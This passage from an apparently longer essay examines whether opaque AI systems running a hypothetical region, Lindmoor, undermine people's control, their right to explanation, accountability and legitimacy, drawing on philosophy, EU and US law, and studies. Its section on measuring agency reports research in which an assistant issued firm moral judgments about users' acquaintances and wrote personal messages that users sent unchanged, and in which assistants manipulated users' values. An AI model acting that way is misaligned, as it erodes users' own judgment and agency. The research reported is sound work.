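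Imagine a room with four buttons. One warms the room, one opens the window, one plays music and one rings a neighbor. Call the button *A* and the outcome *S*. The information that flows from one to the other is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows which button the person will press, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the button is known. Empowerment is the largest difference between the two over all the ways she might choose among the buttons. If she knows what each button does and presses all four equally often, *H*(*S*) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is zero, so she has 2 bits of control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), an introduction to the subject also called *Empowerment*, shows that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes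 a person can reach.

Now suppose someone secretly shuffles the effects among the buttons. As far as she can tell, each button is equally likely to have any of the four effects. Knowing which button she will press no longer reduces the uncertainty about what will happen, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is also 2 bits and her control over the first press is 0. The buttons work as well as before, and a person who knew the new arrangement would still have 2 bits of control.

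She can recover control by trying the buttons. After pressing one, she can choose between its effect and "something else", which is 1 bit of control. After pressing a second button, she can choose among three possibilities, and after a third, she can work out the last button's effect by elimination.

| Buttons already tried | Control over the next press |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1.58 bits |
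| 3 | 2 bits |

How much this helps depends on how often the effects change. If someone reshuffles them after every press, she never has any control. If they change after every third press, she averages about 0.86 bits and never reaches the full 2. If they change after every hundredth, she can have full control for 97 presses out of 100. Lindmoor's residents are close to the worst case, because they see one budget a year and engineers may have retrained the system before the next one.

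A servant can solve the problem without teaching her about the buttons. She asks for music, and he finds and presses the right button. Her requests now determine the outcomes, so she regains her 2 bits, and reshuffling no longer affects her. This works only if he is trustworthy and she understands the four outcomes. If she had to pick from a list in a language she could not read, she would be guessing again, however loyal he was.

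Klyubin and colleagues count only influence the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient will not know he has this power if he never perceives the result. Lindmoor's residents may be in the same position. Every bus journey they take could slightly alter next year's budget, but none of them can see how.

Having more bits of empowerment does not always help a person get what she wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person who has one of four goals and three moves to reach it. A robot can either help her toward her goal or give her a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the four goals. She always reaches her goal with the robot's help and never with the board. But the board gives her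 9 bits of empowerment and the help only about 3.7, so a robot designed to maximize her empowerment would give her the board.

### Who writes the menu

People disagree about whether the servant has given her back everything that matters. *What Success Might Look Like*, a post from the newsletter Working Through AI, holds that understanding outcomes is enough. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose superintelligent AI does work she cannot follow. Each night her AI assistant, Bob, turns that work into interactive models. In the morning she questions him about them for hours, until they have settled on the decisions she needs to make. The post compares her to a consumer who has no idea how to make a product but can often tell when it is broken.

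According to the post, judging a result is sometimes as hard as producing it. In those cases, people would have to work with the AI to reshape the problem until they could engage with it. They would also have to give instructions at the right level. In a comedy sketch described in the post, clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, when they should have told him what they wanted the drawing to achieve.

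The opposing view is that people do not start with a finished list of wants. They form aims by learning what is possible and why, so a person who understands only the options she is given no longer helps decide what the options are. Suppose that Lindmoor's system offers the passenger a taxi voucher, a later bus or a lower fare on another route. She can choose freely among them. But if she learned that the route closed because nearly everyone on it could travel some other way, she might decide that she cares most about the few who can't, and want a small Sunday service for them, which the system had not offered.

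Castro and Rubel (2020) support this view in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, arguing that respecting people's autonomy requires giving them enough information to exercise "evaluative control" and to interpret properly the world and their place in it. Zhu and colleagues suggest building this into software that lets people explore copies of a plan designed for different goals, such as producing more energy or preserving more land, and compare the predicted results before anyone changes the real plan. Zhu and colleagues warn that the alternatives offered can narrow people's thinking, so people need contrasting descriptions of the choice and must be free to reject every option.

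Bob has the same power over Alice. He decides how to simplify the company's work, and in her world AI systems control most of the information that reaches people. The post relies on training the systems never to steer people into giving more predictable feedback. If the training works, Bob won't manipulate Alice, but he may still leave out a possibility that neither of them knew she would care about.

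A defender of the servant could reply that people have always chosen from menus that others wrote. Diners do not know everything the cook could have made, and voters choose among parties they did not found. But a diner who knows that the kitchen has eggs can ask for an omelette without knowing how to make one. Similarly, to ask for something the system had not offered, the passenger would need only a rough idea of what Lindmoor can afford, what closing the route saved and what the region would have to give up to reopen it. She would not need to follow the thousands of considerations behind the budget. If "understanding outcomes" includes outcomes that nobody has offered, the two sides are much closer than they first appear.

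### Understanding enough to speak up

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a statistical model for identifying weak teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why they or their colleagues had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid.

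The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to tell decision-makers what their interests are, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. In her account, a claim to explanation counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and does so without imposing too great a burden.

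One alternative is to give people evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 after he took their personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained. People need to know the reason for a decision before they can see that the reason is bad.

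She asks for two kinds of explanation. People who want to plan need to know what someone in their position generally has to do to get the result they want. People who want to object, or to influence the rules, need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Neither requires a full account of how the institution reached a particular decision. For example, an Australian government algorithm checked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly flagged people with seasonal jobs as owing money. Anyone who knew the general method could see the mistake.

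Vredenburgh also considers a dilemma. Simple explanations may leave out what a person needs, but tailoring them to each person would cost institutions too much. She answers that institutions can keep their complex algorithms and describe them with simpler rules, and that experts can help people use those rules free of charge. This works for the Australian algorithm, which followed a simple rule. It works less well for Lindmoor, where a short rule might miss surprising decisions such as closing the bus route.

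Other philosophers reject the right itself.

- Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.
- Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and that judging the systems by their outcomes is a better way to get the same benefits.
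- Cordasco and Véliz argue that useful explanations must be true and open to independent checks. When people have to discover the right criteria as they go, insisting on such explanations makes decisions less accurate. Self-advocacy therefore cannot support a general right by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases.

Cordasco and Véliz's objection applies most directly to Lindmoor, because no one can list in advance everything a good budget should consider. Taylor's proposal would help the passenger less than it helps the region, because outcomes could be good overall despite a mistake about her route, and she would have no way to find that mistake.

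Buijsman (2026) suggests a compromise in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. He thinks people need the decision explained rather than the AI, so an institution can use opaque AI as long as a human makes the decision for reasons she can state. Lindmoor's planners could use an AI forecast of passenger numbers, decide about the route themselves and tell passengers why. Passengers could then argue back again. But the region would lose some of its good results if the planners decided worse than the system, and there are far too few officials to decide 240,000 cases a day in this way.

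### Answering for a decision

Officials who answer for an AI system's decisions need some control over it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control, partly in response to the debate over autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

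These conditions do not require anyone to approve or explain each decision. A system that acts alone could meet them, while one could fail them even if a person triggers every action. Lindmoor's budget might meet the tracking condition, since it serves residents well, but it probably fails the tracing condition. Engineers may have understood the first version of the system ten years ago, but nobody now can say what the retrained one might do.

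Critics can object that tracking does not settle whose reasons count. A system cannot satisfy both a passenger and a swimmer who want different budgets. The conditions also do not specify how much the responsible person has to understand. If she needs only a general idea of the system's abilities and risks, almost any official could qualify after a briefing. If she has to foresee its decisions, nobody could responsibly run a system more capable than themselves. A reasonable standard would fall between these, like Barrett and colleagues' proposal that decision-makers state in writing what they do and do not understand.

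Institutions can also give a person responsibility without control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her cases, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots had to take over at the most difficult point of the flight. They received much of the blame, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

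Lindmoor's finance minister is an obvious candidate for this role. People take her signature as a sign that someone has judged the budget, and if the budget did serious harm, they would ask why she had signed it.

Experiments suggest that adding a human often provides less oversight than it appears to. Buijsman describes a 2022 study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. In another study, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, so they scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of people who had no AI. In both studies, the people formally in charge did not know when to trust the AI.

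One objection to Elish is that blame is sometimes fair. Zhu and colleagues point out that ignorance does not necessarily excuse an organization that had a duty to learn. A minister who signed for ten years without asking for training, tests or a simpler system would share the responsibility. Another objection is that even unfair blame can be useful, because an official who will lose her job over a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But this helps only if she can act on the risk, such as by delaying an upgrade or refusing a contract. Philosophers also disagree about whether opaque systems ever leave nobody responsible. Buijsman notes that even if someone is always responsible, that person may be unable to explain what went wrong.

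### When AI checks its own work

Much of this argument depends on the assumption that people need understanding to catch mistakes. If AI checked its own results more reliably than people could, some of the four reasons Zhu and colleagues give for wanting understanding would weaken more than others.

| Reason | Their example | If humans no longer need to catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency | Someone who understands different careers reconsiders which goals to pursue | People still have to work out what they want |
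| Effective action | An engineer learns why a program fails so that she can fix it | People may still need to apply a result and recognize its limits |
| Collective governance | Community representatives learn who gains from a public investment and who bears the risk | People still have to settle whose interests come first |
| Epistemic value | Someone studies a machine-made proof out of curiosity | People can still be curious |

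Effective action suffers the most when people lack understanding, because fixing faults is a large part of it. The argument that reflective agency requires understanding is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on humans being better than AI at anything. Even if an AI knew everything about two careers, a person choosing between them would still need some understanding of both to find out which she wanted. The AI might predict her choice correctly, but she wouldn't learn from the prediction why she wanted that career.

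Zhu and colleagues consider a material for storing energy. Automated tests have shown that it performs well enough within certain limits, and further human checks would not change the decision to use it. But the material slowly degrades, and two explanations fit the temperature and usage records equally well. The scientists want to know which explanation is right, while the operators need only to apply the limits and recognize when to call a specialist.

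The storage system keeps running while the scientists study the records separately. They reconstruct both explanations, work out why the existing data are not enough to choose between them, and design a trial in which the two predict different results. If the trial is not worth running, they can stop there, knowing exactly what remains uncertain. If a later measurement casts doubt on either explanation, one named person reviews the science and another checks whether the operating limits are still safe. Without those roles, someone might correct the shared record and nobody would tell the operators.

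The main weakness of this arrangement is that nothing requires the scientists to learn. The storage system earns money whether or not they ever understand it, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that production can postpone learning indefinitely. They want someone to be responsible for the learning and a clear point at which it is complete. They also suggest requiring people to show their understanding before the next decision that depends on it. In Lindmoor, planners might have to explain the last round of route closures before approving another. Because Zhu and colleagues judged their own design, the case does not show that such a plan would work.

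### Measuring users' agency

In 2025 Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released *HumanAgencyBench*, which measures whether AI assistants support people's agency. It scores assistants on whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive. The test used language models to simulate users and grade the answers, so it measures how assistants behave rather than how relying on them for years affects people.

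*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analyzes about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of the worrying cases, Claude passed firm moral judgment on people in the user's life or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and the rate rose over time. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm, not how people's lives went afterwards.

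Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. People may therefore be least likely to complain when an assistant takes over the part of agency that is hardest to delegate. A company that trained its assistant only to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse, and a satisfaction survey in Lindmoor would not reveal it.

Older experiments on people at work also found both benefits and losses. Buijsman describes a study of 758 consultants who worked with or without GPT-4. Those who used it performed 40% better at developing new products, but their ideas as a group were 41% less varied, which gave the company a narrower set to choose from. In a 2024 experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more, and people who had relied on it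 heavily did worst when it later became less accurate. The explanations seem to have helped people keep the ability to correct course.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that a company or government could calculate from its own records. It compares how often people get what they were trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose that people have one of four goals and that every outcome satisfies exactly one of them, so that chance alone would satisfy 25%. If 70% reach their goal, the formula gives

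0.7 log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.75) ≈ 0.64 bits

The result is 2 bits if everyone succeeds and zero if people do no better than chance. The outcomes reveal at least this much about what people wanted. Interpreting the number also requires the success rate, because a system that thwarted every user would score above zero too. It would need information about people's goals to avoid them so reliably.

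So far they have tested their ideas only in simulations. They generated 50,000 random situations in groups of 50. In just 57.8% of the groups, the situation with the most empowerment was also the one whose outcomes revealed most about people's goals. A government could therefore reach different conclusions about how to preserve people's power depending on which quantity it maximized.

The measure also requires someone to list people's possible goals in advance and record which one each person was pursuing. It could show that Lindmoor's residents were getting fewer of the things on the list, but not that they had stopped wanting anything that wasn't on it.

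## Public decisions that officials and citizens cannot explain

Lindmoor's government could help residents reach every goal on such a list and still wrong them by the way it governs. It taxes them, refuses them grants and closes their bus routes, and they have to accept its decisions. A government is legitimate if it has the right to use power like this. Philosophers disagree about whether good decisions can give it that right when nobody can explain them, including the ministers who sign them.

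### Why good decisions may not be enough

Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, traces the demand for explanations to the Enlightenment. Once people believed that each person could make sense of nature, they expected to make sense of society too, and they stopped accepting tradition or mystery as a reason to obey. Waldron thinks this expectation underlies liberalism. In his view, a liberal society must be able to justify itself in terms that everyone living under its rules can follow, and it has no claim on the allegiance of anyone for whom it cannot do so.

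Few people have ever agreed to live under their government, so many liberals ask whether people would or could agree. Waldron compares this to a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient because she would have consented. Immanuel Kant's test is easier to meet: a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it. Lindmoor's residents could easily agree to shorter waits and lower taxes. But Kant said that a law giving a particular class hereditary privileges would fail. If the budget favored certain families in a way that no audit detected, nobody could tell that it had failed the test.

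The liberal philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should know and accept the principles behind their basic institutions, and know that others accept them too, a condition he called publicity. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he added that citizens who argue about the constitution or basic justice should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, and leave out elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. An argument made of thousands of interacting considerations that no one can follow would hardly meet that standard. But Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, so a government with a clear constitution could meet his condition and still close a bus route for reasons nobody knows.

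In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. "Algocracy" is his term for a system of government in which algorithms organize decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that algorithms leave less room for both. He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. Workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route.

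Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than what a system is for, though a government might reply that this is enough for them, as it is for the warehouse workers. His example is an algorithm that picks out likely tax evaders. Because citizens are moral equals, he thinks nobody may coerce them through a system unless they can examine and criticize the factors it uses, though they don't need every technical detail.

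Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Good results settle only the first. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of who was chosen. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. He knows he was chosen but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

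Lazar therefore thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, whereas Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that protects individuals who need to plan or object. If the system correctly refuses a woman a grant, her neighbors may have a complaint even if she has none, because officials are using power in the neighbors' name in a way the neighbors cannot check.

Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque models to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. The comparison is a little unfair to Lindmoor, whose auditors have good evidence that the systems work. But even with that evidence, residents do not know the reasons for a budget, so they cannot endorse or reject those reasons.

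Philip Pettit's objection is about power more than explanation. He understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow and the slave has to keep him happy. Lindmoor's residents likewise live well only as long as the systems keep serving them.

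The parallel is incomplete, because voters can dismiss ministers and ministers can refuse a budget, while a slave has no such power over a master. Pettit accepts that power does not dominate people who control it. But a veto that ministers have no reason to use gives them little control, and even less once the region has lost the staff to manage without the systems. A system with no will of its own may also not be a master, in which case the masters may be whoever can retrain it.

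Pettit's ideal is to remove every possibility of domination. Lazar thinks this is impossible and not even desirable, and prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. Proven limits on what a budget can do would therefore matter more to Lazar than to Pettit, who would also ask whether residents controlled those limits.

### Why they might be enough

The simplest defense of Lindmoor is that governments exist to serve people, so the one that serves them best has the best claim to rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. A driver who obeys a flood warning is safer than one who goes to look at the river. Lindmoor's clinics would pass this test easily. *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a critic of Raz who thinks that people can bind others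 with orders only if they have the standing to hold them accountable. A doctor may always be right about diet and still have no standing to hold her patients to her advice.

Danaher thinks results and procedures both matter. Judging by results alone would let a court justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it made verdicts more accurate. A government could also justify a plainly harmful decision because it had treated everyone with respect, if procedures were all that mattered. He grants that algorithms may improve procedures too, if their designers manage to keep officials' prejudices out of them.

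Defenders of results can also point to drugs such as lithium, which patients sensibly take although nobody fully understands them. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share, and that these are often missing when governments use algorithms. Lindmoor's budget has not been through any such trials. Lazar adds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Someone who cares only about results would disagree, especially if the overthrow brought back months-long waits for surgery.

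*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or their own obligations to the public, but not by itself. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so the standards for human government may not apply to them. This argument helps Lindmoor less than it would help a region with no ministers, because the people who sign Lindmoor's budgets have obligations to the public.

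Some philosophers also doubt that a government must be able to show that it is legitimate. A will can be valid even after all its witnesses have died, and a government might likewise have the right to rule even if its citizens cannot tell that it does. Lazar's example of the constables suggests otherwise, but constables need people to recognize their authority on the spot, and a budget system does not need that in the same way.

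**Delegation that voters approved.** Voters let central bankers set interest rates, and Lindmoor's voters could have approved the budget system in a referendum. Lazar accepts that authority comes from democratic authorization, but he compares authorization to consent, which people must be able to withdraw and which is doubtful if they don't know what they are agreeing to. A patient can still consent to an operation if she knows its purpose and risks, without knowing how the surgeon will tie the stitches. Voters could similarly approve a budget system if they knew its record, its limits and how to end it. Central bankers publish their reasons, but voters could not tell whether the budget system was still pursuing what they had approved, so they would find it harder to renew their approval ten years later.

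Most citizens already cannot explain their country's tax code, but few think this makes taxes illegitimate. Danaher concedes that people already defer to experts on public decisions, but he sees this as a compromise they should escape if they can. Lazar asks only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether officials are using their power properly. A taxpayer can work this out with a lawyer's help, but a lawyer in Lindmoor would not understand the decision any better than her client.

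Much of the disagreement disappears if officials explain the system instead of each decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect in legitimacy, but it accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons and does not require officials to analyze every output. Lazar wants to know what rules the model applies, what data it uses, who authorized it, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, but he doesn't require a technical account of the model.

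Lindmoor could publish its data, test whether small changes reverse its decisions, and trace the system's authority back to the voters. For the power grid, it could also state the rules, such as which hospitals get power first. It cannot state the rules for the budget, because no short rules describe it. So even by Lazar's fairly modest standard, the region runs its grid legitimately, but the legitimacy of its budget is doubtful.

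Danaher looked for ways to keep the benefits of algorithms without shutting people out. Human review fails if no reviewer can follow the system, and it gives experts power if only they can follow it. Drugs or implants that improved people's minds might let more citizens keep up with the experts, but not with the algorithms. Recording what officials do would not help people understand software. An AI assistant for every citizen seemed more practical, but he worried that people would simply defer to it. He gave the example of top chess players who did badly in teams with computers because they second-guessed the computers too often. AI assistants have become far more capable since then, but people who rely on one would need to know whether its explanations are true.

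### A refused grant

Suppose a cleaner in Lindmoor applies for a rent grant and the system refuses her application. She earns 1,400 a month, but the system has also counted the 900 earned by her son, who moved out in March.

| What the office tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Her application has failed, and she may appeal | Ask for another look, without knowing what to correct |
| The main reason was income | Check her own wages, which are right |
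| Her household income is 2,300, and she would have got the grant if it were below 1,900 | See that the total includes someone else's wages |
| The office counts every adult at an address, because they can share the rent | Correct the mistake, and also argue that the rule is unfair to parents whose grown children pay nothing |

Once she reports that her son has left, an official can correct the record and run the system again. Neither of them has to understand how the system works, so people can contest the facts behind an opaque decision as long as they can see those facts.

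Contesting the judgment is harder. Suppose the record was right and the refusal came from thousands of considerations at once. She would then need a reviewer with the power and time to decide differently, and with a standard other than the system's own answer, such as whether the grant was meant for people in her position. But a reviewer who knows that the system is right 98% of the time has a good reason to confirm whatever it decided, so her appeal would be unlikely to change the decision.

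Someone who judges the system by its results could still argue that applicants as a group are better off. Suppose officials wrongly refused 500 applicants a year, and their stated reasons helped half of them win on appeal, which left 250. If an AI system never explained itself and no appeal against it succeeded, it would still do better than the officials if it wrongly refused 200 applicants, but worse if it wrongly refused 300. The argument therefore depends on how many refusals are wrong. Successful appeals are one of the main ways to find out, so a system that nobody can effectively challenge will look more accurate than it is.

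### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. When the basis is a law, as it probably would be for a rent grant, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. An introductory recital mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only guide how courts read the articles.

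An organization cannot easily escape Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under the EU Court of Justice's earlier SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to refusals in Lindmoor if an official signed every one without reading it.

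Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court found this insufficient, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce its decision, and CK sued again. An expert told the Vienna court that she needed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's answer.

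The EU court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could readily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This is the strongest demand for understanding in any of these rules, and it is hard to see how an organization could meet it if nobody there knew what principles its system had applied.

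Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people for public benefits or credit, and seriously affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

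According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. An amendment published in July postponed the rules that classify benefit and credit systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The right in that article therefore formally exists now, but people may be unable to use it until the classification it depends on takes effect.

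In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender cannot simply say that her credit score was too low, but the official commentary allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short or why that mattered.

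| Rule | What the person gets | What she may still not understand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In some cases, a human to hear her objection | Why the system decided as it did |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Why those principles are good ones |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | How the AI reached its output |
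| US Regulation B | The main reasons for refusing credit | How those reasons counted against her |

An explanation is also worth less if it reveals a mistake but no one has to compensate the people harmed. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim damages for harm caused by AI.

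None of these rules would help the passengers on Lindmoor's closed bus route, because the rules protect people against decisions about them as individuals, and a budget is a decision that affects everyone. Traditionally, a minister explains a budget by defending it in front of political opponents who want her job. Lindmoor's minister can still speak in the chamber, but she cannot explain to them why the route was closed.

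### What scientists, companies and governments promise

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closest to recommending what Lindmoor lacks. Its companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, lists legibility among ten principles for managing their risks. The report calls for both an agent's operators and the people affected by its decisions to be able to understand why it acted, as well as reconstruct what it did. It recommends that developers build explanations that go beyond a log of actions. The main report warns that AI companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so their staff may struggle to understand the supervision itself. The consensus sets out research priorities and good practice, but it is not binding.

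On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made human agency one of five values in the new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation for the others, means that models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. These values could make a model a more honest adviser to Lindmoor's finance minister, but they cannot guarantee that an honest explanation of the budget would be short enough for her to follow.

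On November 30, 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Lindmoor already has ministers who can refuse a budget, independent auditors and systems that benefit its people. Its government could sign the compact without finding out why the bus route closed, unless the drafters decide that oversight requires understanding.

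## Whether understanding is valuable for its own sake

Most reasons for wanting people to understand how they are governed concern what understanding helps them do, such as notice faults, correct course or challenge a refusal. If a region's people got all these benefits in other ways, would they still be missing anything? We can't tell from Lindmoor as it stands, because its residents lack some of these benefits as well as understanding.

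### Two equal regions

Suppose Lindmoor fixes its other problems. Its systems are safe, and everybody knows it. An honest AI adviser turns what voters want into budgets, so they control the region as well as any people could. Its government meets every other condition for legitimacy. Aldmoor, a neighboring region that AI also runs, matches Lindmoor in all these ways, and its people are just as healthy, rich and happy. The only difference is that anyone in Aldmoor who wonders why a bus route closed can find out in an evening, and most people know roughly how the budget works, while nobody in Lindmoor knows such things or could find them out.

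Someone who thinks Aldmoor is the better place to live can't give safety or control as the reason. Some people deny that the regions could be equally legitimate, because they think a government has to give reasons its citizens can follow. They can still ask whether Lindmoor would lack anything besides legitimacy. The comparison holds health, wealth and happiness equal, but not well-being as a whole, because people disagree about whether understanding is part of well-being.

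Hedonism is the simplest theory of well-being. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* defines it as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. For a hedonist, the two regions are equally good. If people in Aldmoor enjoy understanding their budget, better concerts in Lindmoor could give people there as much pleasure.

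Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants. On this view, Aldmoor is better only for curious people, and a child who grows up in Lindmoor and never wonders about the budget loses nothing. To avoid this result, a preference theorist could count what the child would want if she were fully informed. But no human could take in full information about Lindmoor's budget, so it is hard to know what she would want.

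Objective-list theories hold that some things, commonly including friendship, achievement and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If understanding is one of these things, Aldmoor is better, even for residents who never think about the budget. But including understanding on the list does not explain why it is good for people.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that more than pleasure matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they were really attached to electrodes. In his 1989 version, people connect for life, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Most people say they would refuse to connect, and many philosophers took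 this as a decisive objection to hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes experiments that have since made the argument look weaker.

| Choice people considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Connecting, in Nozick's 1974 version | 84% refused |
| Connecting, in a shorter version | 71% refused |
| Taking a pill that gives pleasure without hiding the real world | 53% accepted |
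| Leaving a machine they were already in | 13% chose reality |
| What a stranger who had spent half her life in the machine should do | 55% chose the machine |
| Which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should have | More than 90% chose the real one |

People seem partly to prefer whatever life they already have, since few who imagined already being inside the machine would leave it. About a third of those who refused to connect gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might break down. The result for two equally pleasant lives looks strongest, but the researcher did not let people answer that the lives were equally good.

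Even if people are right to refuse the machine, their refusal is little evidence about Lindmoor, where the friends and operations are real. Someone inside the machine could also understand a mathematical proof, because a proof is as valid there as anywhere else. The machine therefore tests whether contact with reality matters, not whether understanding does.

The argument applies better to a Lindmoor whose residents wrongly think they understand than to an honest one, whose residents know they don't. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. Many people think his life is worse than one that feels identical but in which the love and respect are real. If Lindmoor's residents felt well informed because they believed false explanations, their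 position would be a little like his.

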